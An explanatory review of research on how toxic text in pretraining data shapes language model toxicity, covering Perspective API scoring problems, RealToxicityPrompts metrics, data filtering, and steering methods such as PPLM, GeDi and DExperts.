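# How toxic pretraining data shapes language model toxicity, and whether steering offsets it

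## How toxicity is defined and measured, and what steering means

Language models are trained on very large collections of text, mostly from the web. Some of that text is insulting, hateful or obscene, and the models reproduce it. Researchers have tried to reduce this in two ways. Some remove or label toxic text in the training data. Others correct the trained model instead, by training it further or by adjusting its output as it generates text.

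The intuitive view is that the less toxic text a model reads, the less it will write. A rival view is that a model has to read some toxic text before it can represent toxicity clearly, and that a clear representation makes later correction more effective and less damaging. Experiments on this question use the same terms, scoring service and couple of test sets, and the quirks of these tools limit what the results can show.

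In this literature, toxicity means text that an automated classifier scores as rude, disrespectful or hateful. This is narrower than harm, since polite instructions for making a poison would probably score low. The classifier may also give a high score to affectionate swearing between friends.

### How a model learns to write toxic text

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a model's training. The training program shows the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The program then looks up the token that did come next and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that this token would have received a higher probability. For a text of tokens x₁ … x_N, the quantity that training drives down is the cross-entropy loss:

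L = −(1/N) Σ log p(x_t | x₁ … x_{t−1})

The training loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the text people wrote, whether or not that text is toxic. Suppose a phrase occurs 100 times in the training data and an insult follows it 30 times. The model with the lowest loss on those passages predicts an insult with probability 0.3. A model that predicts one with a lower probability has a higher loss, so training raises that probability.

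Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS*, looked for signs of training data's influence in five early models by having each one write without a prompt. GPT-1, which was trained on books, reached high toxicity in fewer attempts than GPT-2, which was trained on web pages. In a sample of 100,000 sentences from GPT-1's book collection, 9.1% counted as toxic. CTRL, a model that takes a code at the start of a text to select a style, wrote less toxic text under its Wikipedia code than the other models did. Because the five models also differ in size and design, these comparisons can only suggest that training data caused the differences in toxicity.

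When researchers prompted CTRL with the opening of a sentence from the web, it generated toxic text under the Wikipedia code almost as often as the other models. Gehman and colleagues found this surprising in a model "trained on just Wikipedia", but their own appendix describes CTRL as one model also trained on web text and books. It had therefore already learned toxic language from the web. The Wikipedia code made that language less likely, but a suitable prompt could still elicit it.

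### Base models, post-training and steering

A base model is a model that has been pretrained but not trained further. It continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably follow requests. Post-training changes the model's weights by training it further on instructions, demonstrations or preferences. Steering changes a trained model's output at the time of use, without changing its weights. The simplest form is prompting the model to be polite. A developer can also use a decoding rule, such as setting the probability of listed words to zero, or activation steering, which alters the model's internal state as it generates text.

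Older papers use "steering" more loosely. Gehman and colleagues also use it for continuing GPT-2's pretraining on non-toxic documents, which changes the weights. A developer can adjust or turn off steering in the narrower sense for each request, but changed weights are part of every copy of the model.

Both kinds of correction can reduce a model's general ability, which researchers often measure by the rise in cross-entropy loss on ordinary text. A model is more steerable when correction greatly reduces its toxicity with little loss of ability. In principle, a model could be steerable without having low toxicity before correction, or the reverse.

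### The Perspective API and its errors

Most of the toxicity scores in these experiments come from the Perspective API, a free online classifier from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, that scores text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service. Researchers used it to filter pretraining data in 29 of them and to evaluate language models in 61.

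The score is usually read as the probability that a reader would find the text toxic, so at 0.7 about seven in ten readers would object. Gehman and colleagues defend this reading because Jigsaw calibrated the classifier, adjusting its raw scores to match the frequency of toxic labels in a reference set. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this doesn't calibrate the scores to real text, because half the reference set was toxic, a higher share than in any real corpus.

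A toxicity score calibrated on a set where half the texts are toxic overstates the probability of toxicity where toxic texts are rare. On the half-toxic set, a well-calibrated score of 0.9 means that 90% of texts with that score are toxic, which is odds of 9 to 1. Suppose that only 3% of texts in a web collection are toxic, and that toxic and non-toxic texts each have the same distribution of scores as before. The odds that a text scoring 0.9 is toxic fall to 9 × 3/97, about 0.28, which is a probability of 22%. The score still ranks texts by how likely they are to be toxic.

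Gehman and colleagues checked the Perspective classifier against their own judgments of 100 web documents and found 88% pairwise agreement and a correlation of 0.83. On 100 texts written by GPT-2, the agreement was 80% and the correlation 0.65. The GPT-2 figures are the relevant ones for experiments on model output, and they mean that any single score is quite noisy.

Some of Perspective's errors are systematic, so they do not average out over many texts as random noise would. In an early evaluation by Jigsaw, its developer, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because it named an identity. Gehman and colleagues found that toxicity scores rose with the likelihood that a text was in African American English, with correlations of 0.16 for the first halves of web sentences and 0.21 for the second halves. This does not by itself prove that the classifier is wrong, since the texts might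 differ in other ways, but it agrees with earlier studies of bias in such classifiers. Hartmann and colleagues collect further cases: Perspective flags reclaimed slurs, misses hateful statements that depend on background knowledge, and gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 when the same insult in English got 0.97.

These errors can go unnoticed in detoxification research. If a team uses Perspective both to filter its training data and to grade the resulting model, the filter removes harmless text by the groups whose speech Perspective misjudges, and the score does not reflect the loss. Both steps also miss implicit hate. A lower score is good evidence that a model writes less of what Perspective detects, which is largely overt rudeness, but weaker evidence about anything else.

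### A scorer that changes, and then closes

Jigsaw has retrained the classifier over the years, often without notice. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring old texts. The classifier rated 21,744 of roughly 99,000 sentence openings as toxic in 2020, but only 11,676 of the same openings in February 2023. The paper reports a 49% drop, though its counts give 46%.

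The drift also changed how models ranked against each other. HELM, a public benchmark that compares language models, had added models at different times and kept each one's original scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models, the share of toxic outputs changed for 13 of them and 24 places in the ranking changed. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd. The main toxicity figure for a detoxification method published only months earlier dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%, though the method had not changed. Comparisons within a single study avoid this problem as long as the team scored everything at about the same time. Between studies from different years, a gap of several points may come entirely from changes in the scorer.

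According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will end after December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to a replacement. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or higher quotas after February 2026.

After that date, even a team that retrained an old model exactly as its makers did could not score its output on the old scale. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, but these cover only existing texts. The workable alternative is to use another classifier to score both new outputs and any saved outputs from the old models. That would test whether one method still beats another, but not whether the original scores were right. Detoxify, the most widely used open replacement, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity and presumably some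 of its errors.

### RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen

RealToxicityPrompts is the standard test of how readily a model writes toxic text. Gehman and colleagues built it from the OpenWebText Corpus, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They split the pages into sentences, scored each sentence with Perspective, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, so toxic sentences are far more common in the set than on the web. They then cut each sentence in half, used the first half as the prompt, and scored it on its own. The prompts average under twelve tokens; 21,744 were toxic and 77,272 were not. Toxicity rarely appears in both halves of a sentence, so many of the non-toxic prompts come from sentences whose second half is toxic.

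To test a model, researchers have it write 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long. The continuations differ because the program picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Perspective scores each continuation without its prompt, and two metrics summarise the scores. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more.

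An invented test with three prompts shows how they behave:

| Prompt | Continuations at 0.5 or more | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 25 | 0.8 |
| B | 0 of 25 | 0.4 |
| C | 20 of 25 | 0.9 |

The expected maximum toxicity is (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.9)/3 = 0.70. The toxicity probability is 2/3, or about 0.67, because prompts A and C each produced at least one toxic continuation. Only 21 of the 75 continuations were toxic, a fraction of 0.28. Prompts A and C count equally towards the toxicity probability, even though almost all of A's continuations were harmless and almost all of C's were toxic.

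Both measures therefore describe something close to a worst case, and they make a model look more toxic than its typical output is. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. If every prompt carried the same risk, a probability of 0.48 over 25 continuations would require only 2.6% of continuations to be toxic, since 1 − 0.974²⁵ ≈ 0.48. Prompts differ in risk, so the true fraction is higher, but it may still be far below half. Results from 25 continuations are also not comparable with results from ten or five, because both measures depend on the number of continuations.

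ToxiGen is a large set of machine-written statements about minority groups, some hateful and some benign. Most of the hateful ones contain no slurs or swearing. It was originally meant for toxicity detection, which is a model's ability to recognise toxic text rather than its tendency to write it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) uses it this way, training each model on labelled examples and then testing how well it classifies new ones. Other researchers use ToxiGen's statements as prompts and score what a model writes next. A high "ToxiGen score" can therefore mean either that a model recognises toxic text well or that it tends to write it.

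### How much of a corpus is toxic

The measured toxic share of a training corpus depends on the unit researchers score and the threshold they choose. Gehman and colleagues scored whole documents and found that 4.3% of those in GPT-2's training data had a toxicity score of at least 0.5. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, split an Nvidia corpus of 339 billion tokens into samples of 2,000 tokens and found that 4.14% reached the same threshold. They take this as agreement with the earlier result, but the match is partly coincidence, because in a separate test on whole documents only 2.5% exceeded 0.5. A long document with one toxic passage can score below the threshold as a whole and still yield a toxic sample.

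C4 is a cleaned snapshot of the web from 2019. Its makers removed every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities. Longpre and colleagues used a version without that step, and filtering it at a toxicity threshold of 0.5 removed about 24% of it.

| Corpus | Unit | Threshold | Toxic share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText Corpus | document | 0.5 | 2.1% | Gehman and colleagues |
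| GPT-2's training data | document | 0.5 | 4.3% | Gehman and colleagues |
| GPT-1's books | sentence | 0.5 | 9.1% | Gehman and colleagues |
| Nvidia corpus | 2,000-token sample | 0.5 | 4.14% | Prabhumoye and colleagues |
| Nvidia corpus | 2,000-token sample | 0.4 | 8.07% | Prabhumoye and colleagues |
| C4 without the word filter | share of data removed | 0.9 | 5% | Longpre and colleagues |
| C4 without the word filter | share of data removed | 0.5 | 24% | Longpre and colleagues |
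| C4 without the word filter | share of data removed | 0.3 | 39% | Longpre and colleagues |

How much text counts as toxic depends heavily on the threshold. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 nearly doubles the toxic share of the Nvidia corpus, and Jigsaw's guidance allows any threshold from 0.3 to 0.9.

The gap between 4% for the Nvidia corpus and 24% for C4 at the same threshold is harder to explain. Highly toxic pages in C4 are about 2.5 times as long as the average page, so if the 24% measures the amount of text, the share of pages might be closer to 10%. The missing word filter must also explain part of the gap. The type of text is unlikely to, because the Nvidia corpus also consists mostly of web pages. The drift that Pozzobon and colleagues measured doesn't help either, because it lowered scores over time, which would make the later C4 figure smaller.

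Scores for long texts are also in doubt because Perspective may process only the beginning. Prabhumoye and colleagues assumed that it processes up to about 20,000 characters, but Hartmann and colleagues report that it scored only the first 501, a limit missing from the published documentation. By Prabhumoye and colleagues' conversion, a 2,000-token sample is about 10,000 characters long, so its score would reflect only the first twentieth of the text. In their appendix, one document of 9,917 characters scored 0.09 as a whole, while its pieces averaged 0.24. The limit could explain this difference, but a classifier that processed the full text could also produce it, so the example is suggestive at most. If the limit did apply, the published shares for documents and long samples reflect only the beginnings of those texts.

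Some experimenters define toxic training data by its source instead of using a scorer, counting everything from a notorious forum as toxic. "10% toxic" then means a tenth of the data came from that forum, including its harmless posts.

### Directions, probes and inference-time intervention

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list layer by layer. A list of a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and texts that share a property often lie towards one side of that space. A linear direction for the property is an arrow from the texts without it to the texts with it. The simplest way to find one is to subtract the average activations of the texts without the property from the average activations of the texts with it. If toxic texts averaged (3, 1) in a toy model with two numbers per token, and non-toxic texts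 averaged (1, 1), the direction would be (2, 0), and only the first number would carry information about toxicity.

A probe is a small classifier that tests whether such a direction exists. It takes the activations a, computes a weighted sum w·a + b, and predicts "toxic" if the result is above zero. Researchers fit the weights w on some labelled texts and measure accuracy on others. With equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts, an accuracy near 50% means that the probe does no better than chance. High accuracy shows that toxicity can be read from the activations, but the model may not use that information when it writes. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the activations and observing the output.

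Inference-time intervention (ITI) does this. It works on attention heads, the components in each layer that gather information from earlier tokens, of which a large model has hundreds or thousands. Its inventors designed it to make models answer more truthfully, and the same procedure serves for toxicity. The researcher runs labelled texts through the model, records the output of every head, and trains one probe per head. The heads whose probes separate the two classes best are the ones to edit, and each gets its own direction v, of length 1 and pointing towards toxicity. Then, for each token the model writes, the program replaces the head's output h with

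h′ = h − ασv

where σ is the usual spread of that head's outputs along v, and α is a strength that the researcher chooses. The weights stay as they were. A larger α removes more toxicity, but it also pushes the activations further from anything the model met in training, and past some point the text degrades.

How soon that happens depends partly on which other features have directions that overlap with v. Models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. Cosine similarity measures the overlap between two directions, and is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. If the direction for toxicity had a similarity of 0.6 with the one for informal speech, a push of 10 units away from toxicity would also move the model 6 units away from informality. The entanglement of a feature is the largest such similarity, ignoring the sign,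 between its direction and that of any other feature. The argument for keeping toxic text in the training data is that it may make toxicity less entangled. A model trained on little toxic text may represent toxicity through neighbouring features, while one trained on more is more likely to learn a separate direction for it, which ITI could then push against with less damage to other features.

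## Steering GPT-2 after it had learned from web text

Gehman and colleagues built RealToxicityPrompts to measure toxicity in existing models, including GPT-2. They then tried to reduce GPT-2's toxicity without retraining it from scratch. Every method they tried helped, but none eliminated the toxicity, which gave later researchers a reason to look at the pretraining data instead.

### Models with different training data

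Gehman and colleagues gave the prompts to the same models they had tested without prompts. They ran CTRL twice, once with its code for web text and once with the one for Wikipedia. The table gives the toxicity probability over 25 continuations.

| Model | Training text | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | books | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | web pages | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | web pages, books, Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.50 |
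| CTRL, web code | mixed, including web pages | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia code | the same mixture | 0.82 | 0.44 |

The toxicity probability depended more on the prompt than on the model. It varied between models by 0.08 on toxic prompts and by 0.16 on non-toxic ones, while toxic prompts raised it by 0.30 to 0.40 for every model. Size seems to matter little, since GPT-3 has about 1,400 times as many weights as this version of GPT-2 and scores almost the same.

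CTRL was trained on web text, whichever code it is given, so the Wikipedia row is not good evidence that clean training data barely helps. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) lists a version of OpenWebText among the model's training data, which may even have included some of the test sentences.

The small gap between 0.44 and 0.50 measures only the effect of a source label when the prompt conflicts with it. Testing how a Wikipedia-only model responds would require training one. GPT-1 is a fairer contrast because it was trained on books instead of web pages. It was the most toxic model on both kinds of prompt, so text from outside the web can evidently be toxic too.

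### Training GPT-2 further on selected text

Continued pretraining is the simplest remedy. Gehman and colleagues scored the documents in the OpenWebText Corpus for toxicity and kept the least toxic 2%, about 150,000 documents with scores of 0.032 or lower. They then trained GPT-2 on these documents for three passes, using ordinary next-token prediction. For comparison, they trained another copy of GPT-2 the same way on the most toxic 2%, whose average score was 0.59.

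| Remedy | Unprompted | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Continued pretraining, non-toxic text | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Continued pretraining, toxic text | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Attribute tokens | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Word filtering | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| PPLM | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

The effect is clearest in the unprompted column. Without a prompt, every attempt carries the same risk, so the share of toxic continuations can be calculated from the toxicity probability. That share was about 1.6% for the original GPT-2, 0.4% after further training on non-toxic text and 10% after further training on toxic text. The two retrained copies differ only in the documents they received, so they are much better evidence that data affects toxicity than the comparison of unrelated models. The added training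 data was also small compared with GPT-2's original training data, which held about 8 million documents.

Further training on non-toxic text made GPT-2 only slightly worse at predicting text. Gehman and colleagues measured perplexity (e^L for a cross-entropy loss of L) on text from GPT-2's original collection. Training on non-toxic text raised it from 18.04 to 18.57, an increase of about 0.03 in the loss. Training on toxic text raised it to 18.53, so the increase probably comes from training on any narrow selection of documents. Even on non-toxic test documents, the copy trained on non-toxic text had a slightly higher perplexity than the original (20.79 against 20.25). Its training text, the least toxic 2% of web pages, may well be unusual in topic and style too.

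Attribute tokens are labels in the training text that a developer can later use to request a certain kind of output. Gehman and colleagues took a random sample of about 150,000 documents, put a "toxic" or "non-toxic" token before each one, and continued pretraining GPT-2 on the labeled documents. At generation time, they put the non-toxic token before the prompt. This lowered the toxicity probability on toxic prompts only from 0.88 to 0.84.

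The weak result from labelling documents may be due to the rarity of toxic ones. Only 2.1% of OpenWebText documents have a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, so if that was the cut-off, about 3,000 documents had the toxic marker and the rest had the non-toxic one. A marker that appears on 98% of documents provides very little information. Labels might work better if they were used from the start of pretraining, with many more toxic examples. The experiment still serves as a rough control. Extra training on a random sample changed toxicity little, so the large drop after training on non-toxic text must come mainly from the selection of documents.

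### Changing the choice of words

The other remedies do not change GPT-2's weights. Vocabulary shifting adjusts logits, the scores a model computes for every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Gehman and colleagues learned how strongly each token is associated with toxic and with non-toxic documents. During generation, they added three times the non-toxic association to each token's logit. The adjustment is the same in every context, so "stupid" is penalized as much in "a stupid mistake" as in an insult.

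Word filtering, an even cruder method, sets the probability of every word on a public list of obscenities and slurs to zero. If a word consists of several tokens, the filter blocks the token that would complete it. Even with this filter, 81% of toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25, so much of the toxicity Perspective detects evidently does not depend on the listed words.

### PPLM: changing the activations at every step

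PPLM, short for Plug and Play Language Model, is an early form of activation steering. Inference-time intervention pushes along a fixed direction, whereas PPLM computes a new push for each token. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, describe the procedure:

1. GPT-2 processes the text so far, and a one-layer classifier estimates from its activations how likely the text is to be non-toxic.
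2. The program calculates how the stored activations for earlier tokens would have to change to raise that estimate. It moves them a small step in that direction, and repeats this 3 to 10 times.
3. GPT-2 computes new probabilities from the altered activations, and the program draws the next token from them.

If H stands for the stored activations and ΔH for the change to them, each step is

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ

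where g is the gradient of log p(non-toxic | H + ΔH), α sets the size of the step, and γ controls how far the program evens out steps of different lengths.

Without limits, steering soon produces unrealistic text that satisfies the classifier. Dathathri and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving too far from GPT-2's original predictions. They also drew each token from a weighted blend of the new and original probabilities, with most of the weight on the new ones.

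The steering method's developers tested it on strings that other researchers had optimised to provoke racist output. Steering cut the share of toxic continuations from 63.6% to 4.6%. It worked less consistently on ordinary one-word prompts naming an ethnic or religious group. The share fell from 10% to 6% for one group and from 12% to 4% for another, but rose from 8% to 10% for a third.

PPLM is slow because every token needs several forward and backward passes through the network. Gehman and colleagues reported that it took 14 seconds per generation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2, so they could test it on only 10,000 of their 100,000 prompts.

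PPLM has the lowest scores in the comparison, but it had only ten continuations per prompt in which to produce something toxic, while the other methods had 25. If every prompt carried the same risk, its toxicity probability of 0.49 over ten continuations would become 0.81 over 25 (1 − 0.51^2.5 ≈ 0.81). Prompts differ in risk, so the true figure would lie between 0.49 and 0.81. Continued pretraining scored 0.59, so it may have reduced toxicity more than PPLM did. PPLM also ran on a larger version of GPT-2 and could choose only among the ten most likely tokens at each step, a restriction that could lower toxicity even without steering.

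A later test casts doubt on PPLM's lead. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) ran PPLM on GPT-2 Large, with 25 continuations and the same sampling rule as for the methods they compared it with. On non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability was 0.518, compared with 0.520 without steering. They had chosen PPLM's settings after trials on only twenty prompts, so better tuning might have helped. But their step size was ten times the one in the earlier test, so weak steering is not an obvious explanation for the small difference.

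### Guidance from a second model: GeDi and DExperts

The next decoding methods avoided PPLM's heavy computation by using a second, often smaller language model to adjust the probabilities. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) trained such a model on online comments, each preceded by a label for toxic or non-toxic. During generation, this model predicts the next token twice, once under each label. For each candidate token, Bayes' rule turns the two predictions into a probability that the text would be non-toxic if it continued with that token. The program then favours the main model's candidates for which this probability is high.

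GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token with GPT2-XL as the main model, compared with 0.060 without steering and 3.1 with PPLM. Human raters scored 100 samples per setting for toxicity on a scale from 1 to 3, and GeDi lowered the average from 1.45 to 1.17 with no loss in rated quality.

DExperts uses two extra models. Liu and colleagues trained an "expert" on comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and an "anti-expert" on comments that at least half the annotators had marked as toxic. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the main model, the expert and the anti-expert, the program draws the next token from

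P = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

where softmax is the function that turns logits into probabilities and α is the strength, which Liu and colleagues set to 2. This is the same as multiplying each token's original probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose the expert gives an insult a probability of 0.02 and the anti-expert gives it 0.08. The ratio is 1/4, so the program divides the insult's original probability by 16 before rescaling. A word that both models find equally likely keeps its relative weight.

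The results below are for GPT-2 Large on non-toxic prompts. Output perplexity measures how improbable the continuations are under a larger version of GPT-2, and lower values usually mean more fluent text.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 32.6 |
| Expert alone, without GPT-2 Large | 0.464 | 40.6 |
| Continued pretraining, non-toxic text | 0.360 | 31.2 |
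| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 |
| DExperts with only the anti-expert | 0.191 | 52.0 |
| DExperts with both models | 0.128 | 32.4 |

DExperts also lowered the toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111 on a version of GPT-3 that Liu and colleagues could access only through OpenAI's online service. Human readers noticed a smaller difference in paired comparisons, judging DExperts less toxic than plain GPT-2 only 10% more often than they judged it more toxic. The two results are compatible because the automatic scores describe something close to a worst case, while the readers compared randomly chosen continuations.

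Continued pretraining cut the toxicity probability by about a third, compared with about half for the smallest GPT-2 after similar training in the earlier experiment. A larger model may need more retraining to change its behavior, but the prompt samples also differed, and the classifier may have changed between the two experiments.

Steering GPT-2 away from an anti-expert, a model trained on toxic comments, was more effective than further training on clean text. About 650 toxic comments were enough to bring the method roughly level with GeDi. A developer can therefore use toxic text to correct a model without including it in that model's pretraining data. The argument for keeping toxic text in pretraining applies mainly to methods such as PPLM and inference-time intervention, which depend on the main model's own representation of toxicity. However, this experiment did not fully separate toxic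 text from the main model's pretraining, since the main model and the anti-expert were both versions of GPT-2 and had already learned from web text.

*UniDetox* (2025) reports uneven results for DExperts across three newer models of about 7 billion parameters. Current activation-steering methods need a separate comparison.

### Whether a model can forget

After continued pretraining on non-toxic text, GPT-2 rarely wrote anything toxic unprompted, but 59% of toxic prompts still led to at least one toxic continuation. Gehman and colleagues asked whether further training can ever make a model "forget" toxic pretraining data. They suggested that the model may have memorised toxic text, or that toxic examples affect the model more than ordinary ones and so are harder to unlearn.

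The experiment allows a simpler explanation. The new documents were almost free of toxic passages, so they contained few examples of a toxic opening followed by a civil continuation, and training on them would have done little to change how GPT-2 continues such an opening. The amount of additional training may also have been too small. The experiment had no comparison model trained on little toxic text, so it could not show how much of the remaining 0.59 came from the old data and how much from the prompts themselves.

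One test is to train two otherwise identical models from scratch, one with toxic documents and one without, and give both the same prompts. If the model trained without toxic documents is about as toxic as one trained on everything and then on clean text, little of the toxic documents' effect remained after the clean text. Another test is to check whether preference training, which rewards some responses over others, changes the components that produce toxic text or only makes the model bypass them.

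*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) compares the toxicity of several detoxified models before and after an attack that tries to undo the detoxification. The method it proposes raised GPT-2 Small's perplexity on toxic continuations from 18.1 to 70.8 and left it largely unchanged on harmless ones. The toxic continuations had therefore become much less likely, but only the attack tests whether they are easy to restore. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) applies unlearning to toxic sentences in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and scores the models on an especially difficult subset of RealToxicityPrompts.

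Both studies start from models that were already pretrained, so they can show how much toxicity can be removed but not whether more exposure makes it harder to remove. Testing that requires pretraining several models on different proportions of toxic text and applying the same correction to each. If the effects of toxic text are hard to remove, models trained on more of it should stay more toxic after correction. But if toxic text helps a model form a clear representation of toxicity, then up to some proportion, training on more of it should leave the corrected model less toxic.

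## Removing toxic documents before training

One test of how much toxic training data matters is to filter the corpus first and train a new model on what remains.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind ran this test with four models of 1.4 billion parameters (weights). They trained one on all of C4 and the other three on versions of C4 without the documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, respectively. All four trained for the same number of steps, so they differ in their training text but not in the amount of training.

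These thresholds are very low. Welbl and colleagues note that the advisable range for moderating online discussions is 0.7 to 0.9. C4 already excluded pages with listed obscenities, and only 0.6% of the documents in this version score 0.5 or more. The mildest filter still removed 15% of the documents, so at least 96% of those it removed scored below 0.5, meaning Perspective rated them as more likely civil than toxic.

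### How far toxicity fell

The table gives the toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts over 25 continuations.

| Highest score allowed | Share of C4 kept | Unprompted | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no limit | 100% | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.17 |

The mildest filter removed 15% of the documents and lowered the toxicity probability on toxic prompts by 0.24. Removing another 63% lowered it by only 0.22 more. Without a prompt, the model trained with a filtering threshold of 0.1 had a toxicity probability 0.02 higher than the one trained with a threshold of 0.2, but this difference probably means nothing because there was only one model per threshold.

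With the strictest filter, which removed every document with a toxicity score above 0.05, the model still had a toxicity probability of 0.41 on toxic prompts. Some toxic passages probably remained in documents with low overall scores, and more would have remained if Perspective scores only the first few hundred characters. The prompts must also contribute, since a rude opening makes a rude continuation more likely.

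This suggests that much of the toxicity GPT-2 showed after further training on clean text (0.59 on toxic prompts) might have appeared even if its original training data had contained no toxic pages. The comparison is loose, since the two models differ in size and design and Jigsaw may have changed the scorer between the two measurements.

### Filtering and steering together

Welbl and colleagues also steered their models, which makes their experiment an early test of whether filtering makes a model harder to correct. One method was PPLM, which changes the activations at every token. The other samples up to four continuations and returns the first one that a second toxicity classifier scores below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none qualifies. The team trained this second classifier separately so that they would not use Perspective both to choose the text and to grade it.

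| Steering | Toxic prompts, all of C4 | Toxic prompts, filtered at 0.05 | Non-toxic prompts, all of C4 | Non-toxic prompts, filtered at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Selection among four | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The model trained on all of C4 was still more toxic with PPLM steering than the filtered model was without steering. PPLM cut the toxicity probability on toxic prompts by 13% in the unfiltered model and 10% in the filtered one. On non-toxic prompts, the cuts were 43% and 47%. If toxic pretraining text made a model much easier to steer, the unfiltered model should have caught up with the filtered one when both were steered.

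This is weaker evidence against keeping toxic text than it looks. PPLM did little on toxic prompts in either model, and the selection rule does not use the model's own representation of toxicity, so a clearer representation had little chance to help. The team also tuned PPLM separately for each model, choosing a step size of 25 for the filtered model and 15 for the other, so the filtered model may have needed stronger steering to achieve a similar cut. They did not report how much steering raised each model's loss, which is needed to compare steerability.

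One measurement is consistent with the rival view. PPLM's classifier, which is in effect a probe, had an F1 score of 0.78 on the unfiltered model and 0.73 on the filtered one. F1 penalises both missed toxic texts and false alarms, so the filtered model seems to represent toxicity a little less clearly. But filtering had removed 78% of the corpus's documents, almost all of them civil, and that could have made the model's representations of many other concepts less clear too.

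### When a high score stops meaning toxic text

A toxicity probability of 0.01 is so low that errors by the scorer could account for it. Welbl and colleagues therefore had people rate 300 continuations for each setting. At least three annotators judged whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt. High-scoring continuations had become rare, so the team picked extra ones and weighted the ratings to correct for the oversampling.

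On average, the human ratings fell along with the automatic scores, so the filters and the steering did reduce toxicity as people see it. But among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, people found far fewer toxic ones than the scores implied, and the gap widened as the team applied stronger methods or more of them. After the strongest interventions, most of these high scores were false positives. For example, a description of a Belgian-style ale scored 0.90, and an advertisement for a music program named "Idiot B+" scored 0.81.

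As toxic text becomes rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the high scores. The same base-rate effect undermines Perspective's calibration on ordinary web text.

Many of the mistakes involve identity words. Among continuations that scored above 0.5, 4.1% of those from the unfiltered model contained the word "gay", compared with 30.2% of those from the model trained on data filtered at 0.05. As a rough check, one member of the team read 50 continuations and judged 34% toxic, 32% harmless and the rest unclear.

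This error probably makes filtering look less effective than it is. If more of the filtered model's high scores are false alarms, its true toxicity is further below the unfiltered model's than the table shows. But the error also means that trying to remove the last few hundredths of the score is not worthwhile, because a developer who pushed it from 0.08 towards zero might mostly be training the model to avoid the word "gay". We can't tell from the human ratings exactly where this begins, because with all three methods combined, only three of the continuations prepared for the raters scored above 0.75.

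### The cost in general ability

The raters saw almost no difference between the models in grammar, comprehensibility or consistency. The models differ more in their loss on held-out text. The table also gives accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts a word from a long preceding passage.

| Model | Loss, least toxic text | Loss, most toxic text | Loss, Wikipedia | LAMBADA accuracy |
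|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 | 50.1% |
| Filtered at 0.2 | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 | 48.5% |
| Filtered at 0.1 | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 | 43.9% |
| Filtered at 0.05 | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 | 34.9% |
| All of C4, smaller model | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 | 41.9% |

"Least toxic" means a Perspective score below 0.1 and "most toxic" a score of at least 0.5. The smaller model has 417 million parameters, under a third as many as the others.

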